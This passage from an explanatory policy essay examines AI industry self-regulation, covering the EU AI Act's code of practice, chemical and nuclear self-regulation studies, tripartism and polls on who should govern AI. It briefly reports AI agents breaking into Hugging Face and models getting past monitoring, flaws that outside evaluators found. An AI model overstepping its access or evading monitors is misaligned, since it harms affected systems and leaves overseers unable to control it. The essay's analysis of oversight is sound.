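About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and objected to the one on copyright. The copyright chapter contains five measures, including one to identify and respect website owners' reservations of rights when collecting material from the web (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). No major Chinese developer was on the list of signatories.

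A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act, and Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general-purpose AI code* notes that such a company must show how its other measures comply. The Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, but it did not promise to presume that they comply, as Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) points out.

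The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and in serious cases restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

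The Commission can check a signatory such as Google against the code, but it has to examine the methods of Meta, which did not sign, from scratch and can ask it more questions. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account a company's commitments under the code. This is fairly full co-regulation, and a signatory has much more to lose than under the White House's pledges or the Frontier Model Forum's agreements.

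The same legal effect makes a weak passage in the code more serious. If the Commission judges companies mainly by the code, a duty in the Act that the code leaves out may go unenforced. A member of the European Parliament complained about such discrepancies, and the Ombudswoman asked the Commission to explain them, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. One possible gap concerns the reporting of energy consumption, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

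### The Advisory Forum and the duty to balance

Neither the consortium nor the drafting of the code had to include equal numbers of companies and outsiders. The AI Act does require a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and between small and larger firms, on its Advisory Forum. The Forum is a standing group that gives technical advice to the Commission and to the board of EU member states that coordinates the Act. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency and three European standards bodies have permanent seats. The provisions on the Forum have applied since August 2025.

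Industry-led bodies can promise balance and later drop it, as the Frontier Model Forum's missing advisory board shows. The Commission would be breaking the law if it did the same, because its forum must balance commercial and non-commercial members. But "non-commercial" is a wide category. In a forum with 40 appointed members, the Commission could fill the 20 non-commercial seats with 15 academics and 5 charities and meet the requirement without appointing any unions or consumer groups. The Commission also chooses the members, for two years at a time.

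The Forum has no power over the code or any other rule. It elects its own co-chairs, must publish a yearly report, and prepares opinions when the Commission or the board asks for them. The law guarantees balance in this advisory body, while the drafting of the code, which determined its wording, was open to whoever had the staff to follow it. As at MLCommons, that favoured large companies. A charity with one policy officer could register for all four working groups but would still have had two weeks to answer the first draft.

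The Forum is at least hard to abolish. NIST changed its consortium's name, aims and rules with a notice and a contract amendment. To remove the duty to balance, the Commission would have to persuade the European Parliament and the member states to amend the Act. They are able to do so, and in July 2026 they postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Discrimination had been dropped from the code's compulsory list, against the rights groups' wishes, partly because other rules were supposed to deal with it. Some of those rules will now apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

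## Evidence on whether outside participation makes self-regulation more effective

A legal duty to balance an industry body's membership makes AI safer only if the outsiders change what companies do. There isn't yet enough evidence from the AI coalitions to tell whether they do. The Frontier Model Forum has six large members, and nobody measured how safely each one behaved before it joined. No law requires every developer to report the same kind of harm each year. Researchers can't use the scores for AI pledges to separate the effect of membership from that of company size either.

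Chemical companies are much easier to study because US law makes factories above a certain size report their toxic emissions whether or not they belong to a self-regulatory scheme. Researchers can therefore compare members with non-members over many years.

### Responsible Care before outside auditors

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation, because most people did not distinguish one company from another. Five years later the main US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety practices that all its members had to adopt.

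The programme's codes contained more than 100 practices but set no performance levels. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could arguably satisfy by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's influential 2000 study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

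Outsiders had a small part in the programme. It had a Public Advisory Panel until 2000, according to Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics*, a personal essay critical of the industry. Members also had to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, phoned 192 facilities with nine questions about those policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and only 17% of those, or about 19 facilities, answered every question. When the group tried again in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share what the programme required.

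To see whether the programme reduced pollution, King and Lenox used emissions reports from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, for the years 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers made two adjustments so that they could compare plants fairly:

- They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
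- They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in that year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure.

Members were dirtier than other firms in their branch of the industry when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

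The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half. An executive could truthfully have reported great progress under Responsible Care, but non-members were making progress too. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. If he was right, outsiders influenced the industry, but mostly without taking part in the programme.

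One weakness of the comparison is that companies chose whether to join. If those with the hardest pollution problems joined to improve their image, members would look worse than non-members even if the programme reduced their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They looked for circumstances that would push a company into the programme without directly affecting the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, but should not by itself change what Dow's plant in Louisiana emits. If emissions in Louisiana change when such pressure makes Dow more likely to join, the programme is probably the cause.

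A study of an industry self-regulation programme found that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. For comparison, the average plant in the sample was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, used a smaller sample and found no clear average effect on pollution per employee, with a margin of error running from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The size of any harm is uncertain, but neither paper gives much reason to think that membership reduced pollution.

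However, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about three serious accidents per 100 plants each year, a drop of 69.3%. An accident counted as serious if it involved at least one death or three hospitalisations. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even that smaller reduction would have saved $180 million a year.

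One possible reason the programme reduced accidents but not pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while neighbours bear much of the harm from toxic emissions. Companies may need little outside pressure to adopt advice that protects their own property. By this reasoning, AI developers will readily share ways to prevent model theft, but they have less reason to spend money on preventing a disaster that would mostly harm other people. An advisory panel like the chemical industry's would probably not change that.

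### The effect of mandatory certification

In 2002 the American Chemistry Council decided to replace self-assessment with certification by independent auditors in its voluntary programme. By then, government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's 2013 draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. From 2005, accredited auditing firms visited members' headquarters and plants, and members had to renew their certificates every three years.

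Two studies tested whether certification helped by comparing the change in members' performance from before to after 2005 with the change at other plants over the same years. If emissions fell by 20% in both groups, for example, the estimated effect of certification would be zero.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that third-party certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions, using data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no such effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. Certification may still have had a modest benefit, which could be hard to detect because serious accidents are rare and emissions often stay flat for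 years and then drop when a plant installs new equipment.

The most likely explanation for the pollution result is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but not whether its emissions were low. A heavily polluting plant could therefore be certified. For accidents, Li and colleagues suggest that companies were already following the safety rules out of self-interest, which left auditors little to improve.

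Studies of ISO 14001, the international environmental standard on which Responsible Care modelled its certification, are more encouraging. The 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues describes two careful studies in which certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others, although a third found no link. Facilities usually seek ISO certification voluntarily, so they may have been readier to change than the Council's members, who had to accept certification or leave.

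The lesson for AI is to be careful about what an auditor certifies. Under the White House Accord, an outsider is to assess whether a company's controls work, which sounds more demanding than the chemical industry's Responsible Care certificates. An auditor who only confirmed that a developer had a safety framework and held regular meetings about it would repeat Responsible Care's experience. An evaluator can learn whether a developer's monitoring works by trying to get past it.

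### Self-policing under government inspection

Government inspectors can make companies' promises more reliable. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to look for their own violations and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency, which offered lower penalties in return.

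Facilities were more likely to keep this commitment when regulators heavily monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made it without being explicitly threatened. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

Inspections helped and explicit threats did not. One possible reason is that a company under regular inspection expects someone to notice if it stops trying, while a company that makes a promise to escape a threat has little reason to keep it once the threat is over. The White House's 2023 commitments came with no such inspections.

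The finding only partly applies to AI. Clean Air Act inspectors knew what a violation looked like and had many to find, whereas a government tester examining a new AI model may not know which dangerous behaviour to look for. The study also measured the effect of surveillance by public officials, so it doesn't show what a charity with a seat on a company-led board would have achieved.

### Forty initiatives with civil society on their boards

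Civil society has seats on governing bodies in many other industries, but not at the Frontier Model Forum. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviews 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives, which companies and other groups govern together, including the Forest Stewardship Council, Fairtrade International and the Global Network Initiative. Among those that disclose who sits on their main decision-making body, 98% include both industry and civil society and 40% include governments. Only 13% include the people the standards are meant to protect, such as farm workers or communities near mines.

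MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began at Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, examined multi-stakeholder initiatives, drawing on ten years of work that included hundreds of interviews, observation of meetings, and a review of more than 1,500 pages of rules and procedures. It concluded that the "grand experiment has failed" as a way of protecting human rights. It found that child labour and forced labour persisted in industries and companies that the initiatives covered, and that companies had kept control over the most important parts, such as the systems for detecting abuse and compensating victims.

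The review found that the initiatives were good at building trust and sharing knowledge. They could achieve something when companies really wanted to change, but could do little once companies stopped wanting to. This fits Access Now's experience at the Partnership on AI.

The review has no comparison group, so it can't show how much worse the abuses would have been without these bodies. Its finding of "little evidence" of protection may partly mean that nobody measured it. MSI Integrity also blames the corporate form and now promotes worker- and community-owned businesses. Many readers will think this conclusion goes far beyond the evidence. Still, if seats for civil society were enough to make companies behave well, at least some of these 40 bodies should have had clearer successes.

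Its point about affected people is harder to apply to AI. A farm worker can tell an inspector that the foreman withholds wages. An AI-assisted biological attack could harm anyone, and being a potential victim gives a person no special knowledge of how to prevent one. People rejected by an AI hiring tool are more like the farm worker, because they may notice a pattern the developer has missed.

### The nuclear industry's self-regulator

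The best example of self-regulation that appears to have worked, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had no civil society seats. American reactor operators founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, told its history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' fear that another accident at any one plant could shut down the whole industry.

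INPO relies on inspection by people who know the work:

1. A team of INPO staff and experienced employees from other operators spends time at a plant, watching people work as well as reading records.
2. The team discusses the problems it finds with the plant's managers, and INPO gives the plant a grade.
3. The chief executives of all the operators learn one another's grades at a private meeting, where a poor one is embarrassing.
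4. The industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account, so a badly run plant can also pay more for its cover.
5. If an operator still refuses to improve, INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant.

Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO rarely had to do this. An operator that knows the NRC can close its plant has good reason to listen to private advice from industry peers.

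The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its plant reports confidential so that staff will speak openly about mistakes. A project of the consumer group Public Citizen sued to obtain INPO reports held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could keep them secret because INPO had provided them voluntarily and did not normally publish them.

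Rees considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, and emergency reactor shutdowns did become much less common in the 1980s. But the NRC had also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and the operators were gaining experience. Nobody can compare INPO's members with non-members because every operator joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted in their working paper that researchers struggle to isolate a scheme's effect when almost all the firms in a concentrated industry adopt it together. A standards body that every frontier developer joined at once would be just as hard to evaluate.

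The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the strongest evidence that government backing can matter more than seats for civil society. Like nuclear power, AI has few companies, and a disaster at one could bring severe restrictions on all of them. But two differences make INPO harder to copy in AI. Most nuclear operators were regional utilities that did not compete for customers, so they lost little by teaching one another, while AI developers race to release similar products. And no American agency can yet shut down an AI model on safety grounds under a law written for that purpose, so an AI version of INPO would lack the regulatory threat that backed INPO's demands.

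### Capture, and a third party to prevent it

INPO depends on the agency that backs it staying independent of the industry. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain the regulation they want, because a few companies each have a great deal to gain from a favourable rule, while the cost to each member of the public is too small to be worth fighting over. The companies therefore pay for lobbyists, and the public mostly doesn't get involved. An agency can also be captured without bribes, because its officials may hope for jobs in the industry, rely on it for information, or come to see problems as the industry's engineers do.

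Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a remedy in *Tripartism* (1991), which they developed in their book *Responsive Regulation* a year later. They would give a public interest group three powers: access to all the information the regulator has, a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate, and the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. Their argument rests on these premises:

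- A regulator and a company often get better results by cooperating than by fighting over every breach.
- Cooperation works best when the same people deal with each other repeatedly and officials have discretion to overlook small faults.
- Those conditions also make it easier for the company to capture the regulator.
- A group with different interests can expose or challenge a corrupt bargain, provided that it knows about the bargain and can act on it.
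- Other groups can compete for the role, so a company that wins over one of them may soon face another.

In a hypothetical case, a developer can save $10 million by running a weaker safety test than the rules require. The regulator has a 10% chance of finding out, and the penalty is $40 million. The expected penalty is $4 million, so a company that cares only about money would break the rule.

Suppose an outside group also has a 20% chance of finding the violation and can take the company to court. If the two search independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The company then faces a 28% chance of a penalty and an expected cost of $11.2 million, so it runs the proper test.

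| Who is watching | Chance of a penalty | Expected cost to the company | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator alone | 10% | $4 million | Weaker test |
| Regulator and a capable group that can sue | 28% | $11.2 million | Proper test |
| Regulator and an underfunded group that finds only 5% of violations | 14.5% | $5.8 million | Weaker test |
| Regulator and a captured group that keeps quiet | 10% | $4 million | Weaker test |
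| Regulator and a capable group that can only publish, at a cost to the company of $5 million in lost business | 10% | $5 million | Weaker test |

With these figures, the group must find more than one violation in six on its own to change the company's decision. It must also look in different places from the regulator. If it saw everything the regulator saw and a little more, the total chance of detection would be only 20%, and the expected cost of $8 million would be too low. A captured group can make things worse. If its approval reassured the regulator and led it to halve inspections, the expected penalty would fall to $2 million.

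The company might also try to win over the people who watch it. Suppose it would spend $4 million on lobbying and well-paid jobs for former officials to keep the regulator friendly, and save $10 million as a result. If it also had to spend $7 million to win over the outside group, the total of $11 million would exceed the savings. But if the group depends on the company's grants and would keep quiet for $2 million, winning over both would cost only $6 million and still be worthwhile.

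Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that a group can also be too zealous and wreck useful cooperation by suing over trifles. Companies may then tell the regulator less, since whatever they disclose also goes to someone who can use it in court. For frontier AI, some of the disclosed information could also help a terrorist. A government could limit access to groups with security clearance, but this would leave fewer groups to compete for the role, and officials would be choosing their own watchdog.

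The chemical industry already had part of what Ayres and Braithwaite wanted, since the public could read every large plant's emissions figures and the Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, thought Responsible Care needed more of this and argued for a tripartite approach. AI has no equivalent law for a charity to sue under, but an AI coalition could sign a contract with outside groups that lets them enforce its rules. MSI Integrity points to worker-designed schemes with legally enforceable standards as an alternative to the bodies it criticises.

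### Separating the possible causes

Outside participation usually arrives together with other changes, so it is easy to credit it with their effects. The schemes differ in which of these they had:

| Scheme | Who checks | What a company risks | Civil society's part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The company itself; peers from 1996 | Expulsion, never used | Advice | No sign of less pollution; fewer accidents |
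| Responsible Care from 2005 | Independent auditors of management systems | Loss of membership | Little or none known | No detectable further effect |
| Self-policing under the Clean Air Act | The company, with government inspectors behind it | Legal penalties | Not measured | Promises kept more often under heavy inspection |
| INPO | Peers from other operators | Embarrassment, insurance costs, closure by the NRC | None | Better safety record, but no comparison group |
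| 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives | Mostly auditors | Usually little | Seats on almost all boards | Little evidence of protection |

Verification alone did not produce a measurable improvement at Responsible Care, and giving outsiders seats does not seem to have been enough to do so in the 40 initiatives. The two schemes with better results both had a public agency that could punish companies, which suggests that penalties and the threat of law explain much of their success. But this is only a comparison of five very different cases, and the accident figures from the 1990s don't fit this explanation well, since companies improved even though they faced no real threat from the programme.

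King and Lenox similarly suggested, from their own study, that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent enough to judge fairly and informed enough to know what a company is doing. They thought a state agency, independent certifiers, journalists or campaign groups could fill this role. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later wrote that effective programmes use either pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation to discipline members. On this account, civil society can substitute for the state, but its influence comes from its ability to hurt a company's reputation, which it can do without a seat in the programme.

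None of these studies isolates the effect of giving outsiders a seat. To do that, researchers would need to compare similar companies under the same rules, penalties and auditors, with outsiders voting in some cases and not in others. A seat might still help indirectly, because outsiders with votes could insist that auditors measure emissions instead of checking paperwork, or stop a board from protecting a member that breaks the rules. This argument is sensible, but there is much less evidence for it than for the value of inspections backed by penalties.

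Selection bias can make self-regulation or outside evaluation look more or less effective than it is. In the working paper on Responsible Care, membership was associated with roughly 20% more pollution per employee before Gamper-Rabindran and Finger corrected for which firms joined, and only about 3 to 5% more afterwards, so much of the apparent harm came from the kind of company that joined. A careful AI developer might invite evaluators because it expects to do well, which would make evaluators look more useful than they are. But OpenAI brought in evaluators after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a crude comparison would associate evaluators with accidents.

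A developer could help test whether outside participation works by choosing at random which of its training runs outsiders examine. If its own staff later found fewer unfixed flaws in those runs than in the others, the developer could attribute the difference to the outsiders' examination. We could infer little about the rest of the industry from one company's results, but they would be better evidence than any comparison of six members with a few non-members.

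### Rare disasters and few companies

Counting disasters will not show whether an AI coalition works. Suppose that each of six developers has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any given year, and that outside participation would halve that chance. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 55% without the outsiders and 74% with them, so a decade without a disaster would be the most likely outcome either way. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran could study serious accidents only because they had almost 3,000 plants and 14 years of records.

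Penalties imposed after a disaster also lose much of their deterrent effect. A company can't pay more than it is worth, however many people it has harmed, and it may expect a government to rescue it. Penalties therefore have to apply to earlier conduct, such as skipping a test or disabling a monitor, which outsiders with enough access can detect before anyone gets hurt.

But inspectors who concentrate on procedures may, like Responsible Care's auditors, certify good systems with no visible effect on results. The nuclear industry addressed this problem by tracking events, such as emergency shutdowns, that are much more common than meltdowns and may give warning of one. AI developers could count how often a model gets past its monitoring, how long a reported jailbreak goes unfixed, or how many dangerous actions staff discover only afterwards. Such a count would include flaws like those METR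 and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026. If every developer had to report these figures in the same form, whether or not it belonged to a coalition, researchers could eventually compare members with non-members, as the emissions register allowed them to do for chemical companies.

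## Arguments over whether outside participation makes self-regulation legitimate

The case for including outsiders rests on more than results, because a coalition could make AI safer and still have no right to decide how much risk other people must live with. It could also win the public's trust without deserving it. Opinion polls can measure whether people see a body as legitimate, but establishing that it is justified in making rules for them requires argument.

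### Public opinion on who should make the rules

Pollsters have put the question to Americans in several ways:

- In 2025 Gallup asked a nationally representative sample of adults who should create rules for companies that develop AI. As Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 54% chose the US government, 53% chose companies working together, and 16% would let each company write its own rules. On who should test AI systems before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company.
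- The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine the development of AI that matches or exceeds human experts. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations took the first three places. The companies developing AI came fourth.
- In June 2026 Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked 1,690 adults whether they supported particular regulations. Independent review before release had 89% support, and 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk.
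- In September 2026 Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.
- In the same month, 86% of adults in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies.

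Gallup's figures are the most favorable to industry-led coalitions. The answers add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently choose several, and at least 7% must have chosen both government rules and shared company rules. The other polls show strong support for independence, but a respondent who wants "independent" standards may be thinking of a federal agency, a university or a charity. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and it encourages independent researchers to run more surveys like its own.

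The public does not have much faith in the government either. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 44% of US adults trusted the country to regulate AI effectively and 47% had little or no trust in it. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Independent experts might therefore do more for a coalition's public standing than officials would, though none of these questions covered seats for charities.

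Polls also can't show whether involving people changes their minds. A 1990 experiment offers some evidence, although it had nothing to do with AI. The psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task and a target for how much work to do. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who commented too late to change the target thought it fairer than those who couldn't comment did.

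*Developments in the Law*, from the Harvard Law Review, similarly argues in the context of AI that people want "the courtesy of being heard". If people respond to AI governance as the students did, a coalition could look more legitimate after a consultation that had no chance of affecting its rules.

### Bearing a risk and having a say in it

The most common argument for outside participation has two premises and a conclusion:

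1. People who bear a serious risk should have a say in it.
2. The risks of frontier AI fall largely on people outside the companies.
3. So the companies may not decide alone how much risk is acceptable.

In *Society bears AI risks. It must have a say in AI governance*, Upreti makes this argument from India, where he sees private firms holding the technical knowledge while the public bears the risk.

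The first premise is too broad unless it limits what counts as a "risk". A new supermarket may ruin the shop next door, but few people think the shopkeeper should have a vote on whether it opens. The premise is more convincing for serious harm to people who did not agree to the risk and can't avoid it, such as patients whose hospital loses its records to an AI-assisted attack. Someone who uses a chatbot, by contrast, accepts some risk.

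The second premise leaves out the benefits, which the public also shares. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Sam Altman saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Altman has a point, since a rule that prevents every misuse could also delay a medicine. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. This objection holds even if Altman's choice is right, because it concerns who is entitled to decide.

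The argument also does not require giving charities seats on industry bodies. People have a say over car safety through the legislators they elect, without sitting on carmakers' committees, and an AI industry body that followed rules set by an elected legislature would satisfy the argument in the same way. The case for seats is therefore strongest where there is little law. Caio Machado of The Future Society told CIVICUS Lens' *AI Governance* (2026) that safeguards in that situation depend largely on each company's policies.

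The dispute over when AI developers should report users to the police shows how hard it is to choose someone to speak for the public. OpenAI faces 38 lawsuits over its alleged failure to warn police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A victims' group would probably want developers to report threatening conversations readily. A privacy group might want them to report very few, because most people who write something alarming never hurt anyone. A single seat for civil society could not represent both groups.

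Organised groups also differ in their priorities. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compared four open letters on AI from July to October 2026. In one, 1,386 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help buy time for safety work. Two others dealt with outside evaluation. The fourth, with 84 signatories mostly from Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the rich West, focused on human rights and inequality. The signatories of all four wanted independent oversight, but few people signed more than one letter. Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative, which helped organise the fourth letter.

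A randomly chosen citizens' assembly can be more representative than a handful of charities, and it can answer broad questions such as who should be responsible for harm. Tech Policy Press' *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* describes an assembly in which participants blamed individual users for misuse, but more of them wanted to hold developers and the organisations that deploy AI accountable. An assembly that meets for a few weekends is less suited to monitoring a company for years.

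AI could help many more people take part by summarising their comments. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* concedes that a document based on an unrepresentative group would have limited legitimacy, but replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. But women could use the vote to change the law once they had won it, so a coalition that starts with a narrow group would need to give excluded people some way to change its rules. AI summaries may also distort what people wrote. Noema cites an Economist investigation which found that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average respondent in an 88-country survey.

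Even a perfectly representative American assembly would give people outside the United States no say. Unver (2025), in *Democratic AI governance*, defines democracy as giving each individual "a fair and equal opportunity of influence", and someone in Lagos has almost no opportunity to influence a company in San Francisco. Finlay (2026), who runs the Partnership on AI, looks to the UN in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. The UN's 193 member states set up a scientific panel of 40 researchers from different regions. The panel can give every country the same evidence, which matters to governments that can't test models themselves. But it doesn't write rules for developers, and some of the states that set it up don't hold free elections.

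Future people are even harder to represent because nobody can consult them. A coalition could appoint a trustee to argue for them, but future people could not dismiss a bad one. Companies can also claim to speak for future generations by promising that faster progress will cure their diseases. It might be reasonable to limit the trustee to harms that later generations could not undo, such as a permanent loss of control over AI, and to require written reasons.

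### The democratic authority of governments

An elected government can claim to represent a whole country, while an invited charity may represent only its members or only itself. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy warns that leaving industry to define safety measures "risks ceding democratic sovereignty". Officials might therefore seem to give a coalition authority that charities lack.

Much of a government's authority comes from how it makes decisions. Legislators debate a bill in public, courts can strike it down, and voters can remove the people who passed it. A rule that an official votes for on a private board has gone through none of those steps. The coalition gains the official's knowledge and perhaps some prestige, but its rule does not gain the authority of a law.

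That difference matters most when a government uses a private body to do what the law forbids it to do. Rights groups feared this when officials took seats on the terrorist-content forum's advisory committee. American law offers some protection, because the Supreme Court held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. But people have to know about the pressure before they can sue.

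A government's decision not to regulate AI doesn't forbid companies from being more careful than the law requires. One could argue that voters made their choice when they elected President Trump, who openly opposes strict AI rules, and that a private body has no business imposing limits they did not ask for. But voters choose a president for many reasons, and four in five people in Verasight's poll wanted the government to be able to block dangerous systems.

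The Trump administration has at times done more than decline. Austin reports that Trump threatened the frontier companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. The White House Accord then approved regular meetings between the companies on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission attended the signing, and the next morning he revealed that his agency was investigating several signatories. Within days Trump had put him on the task force that manages the government's relations with them.

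Austin concludes that the administration can approve the cooperation it likes and save antitrust enforcement for use against a slowdown. The investigation may have a more ordinary purpose, since it had begun weeks earlier and concerns harm to consumers. But an official at the commission said, "We need to win this SI race absolutely". A government that wants to win a race shares some of the developers' reasons to hurry, so its approval is weaker evidence that a model is safe.

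A formal regulator could have the same conflict. In June 2026 Google proposed an industry-funded regulator for frontier AI under a federal agency. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, points out that the regulator would have to balance safety with "speed to market in a global race", and that giving the government early access to powerful models would bring companies and national-security agencies closer together. Early access may well help the government prepare for attacks, but it also gives officials a stake in the models they are supposed to judge.

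Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. But if the president appointed the standard-setters and auditors, the White House would regain control, and if the companies appointed them, they would be choosing their own judges. Dividing the appointments between legislators of both parties, scientific academies and civil society groups, with fixed terms, would make it harder for any one group to control the appointees, but only a law could give them a mandate from voters.

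### Participation without power

Outside participation can do harm if it lends respectability to decisions that others have already made. Critics call this "participation-washing". The sociologist Mona Sloane and her co-authors warned against it in 2020, in a critique of machine learning projects that use people's labour or opinions but give them no control. They distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice, the last meaning roughly a lasting partnership on fair terms. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* makes the charge against AI ethics boards and stakeholder round tables, accusing organisers of creating "the illusion of democratic oversight while retaining complete control over outcomes".

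The charge holds only if the outsiders' presence makes a decision look better, they had no real influence on it, and the public cannot tell. The students' reaction in 1990 makes the first condition plausible. Whether the second is met varies from case to case. Public comments helped to extend the Partnership on AI's guidance to companies that adapt other developers' models, and GIFCT's board must now answer its advisers formally. Partial influence can protect people, which a group cannot do by refusing every imperfect offer.

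The third condition is the easiest to change. A coalition can publish what each outside group asked for, what the coalition changed as a result, and who dissented. Readers could then see, for example, if a rights group had attended six meetings and lost every argument. A company that refused to publish this record would make the charge of participation-washing more believable.

Whether partial influence is better than none also depends on what the group gives up by joining. Suppose a charity has a 30% chance of improving a testing rule from inside a coalition, and values the improvement at 10 points. The expected gain from joining is 3 points. But suppose some legislators would see the charity's name on the coalition's website and think the problem solved, cutting the chance of a law worth 100 points from 20% to 15%. The expected loss is then 5 points, so the charity should stay out. If Congress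 was never going to act, or no legislator cares which charities have joined, there is no such loss and the charity should join.

These figures are invented, and no charity could estimate its own with much confidence. But they illustrate how groups with the same aims can reasonably disagree about leaving, as Access Now and the ACLU did over the Partnership on AI. A group that stays can reduce the downside of staying by calling for a law whenever it endorses a voluntary rule.

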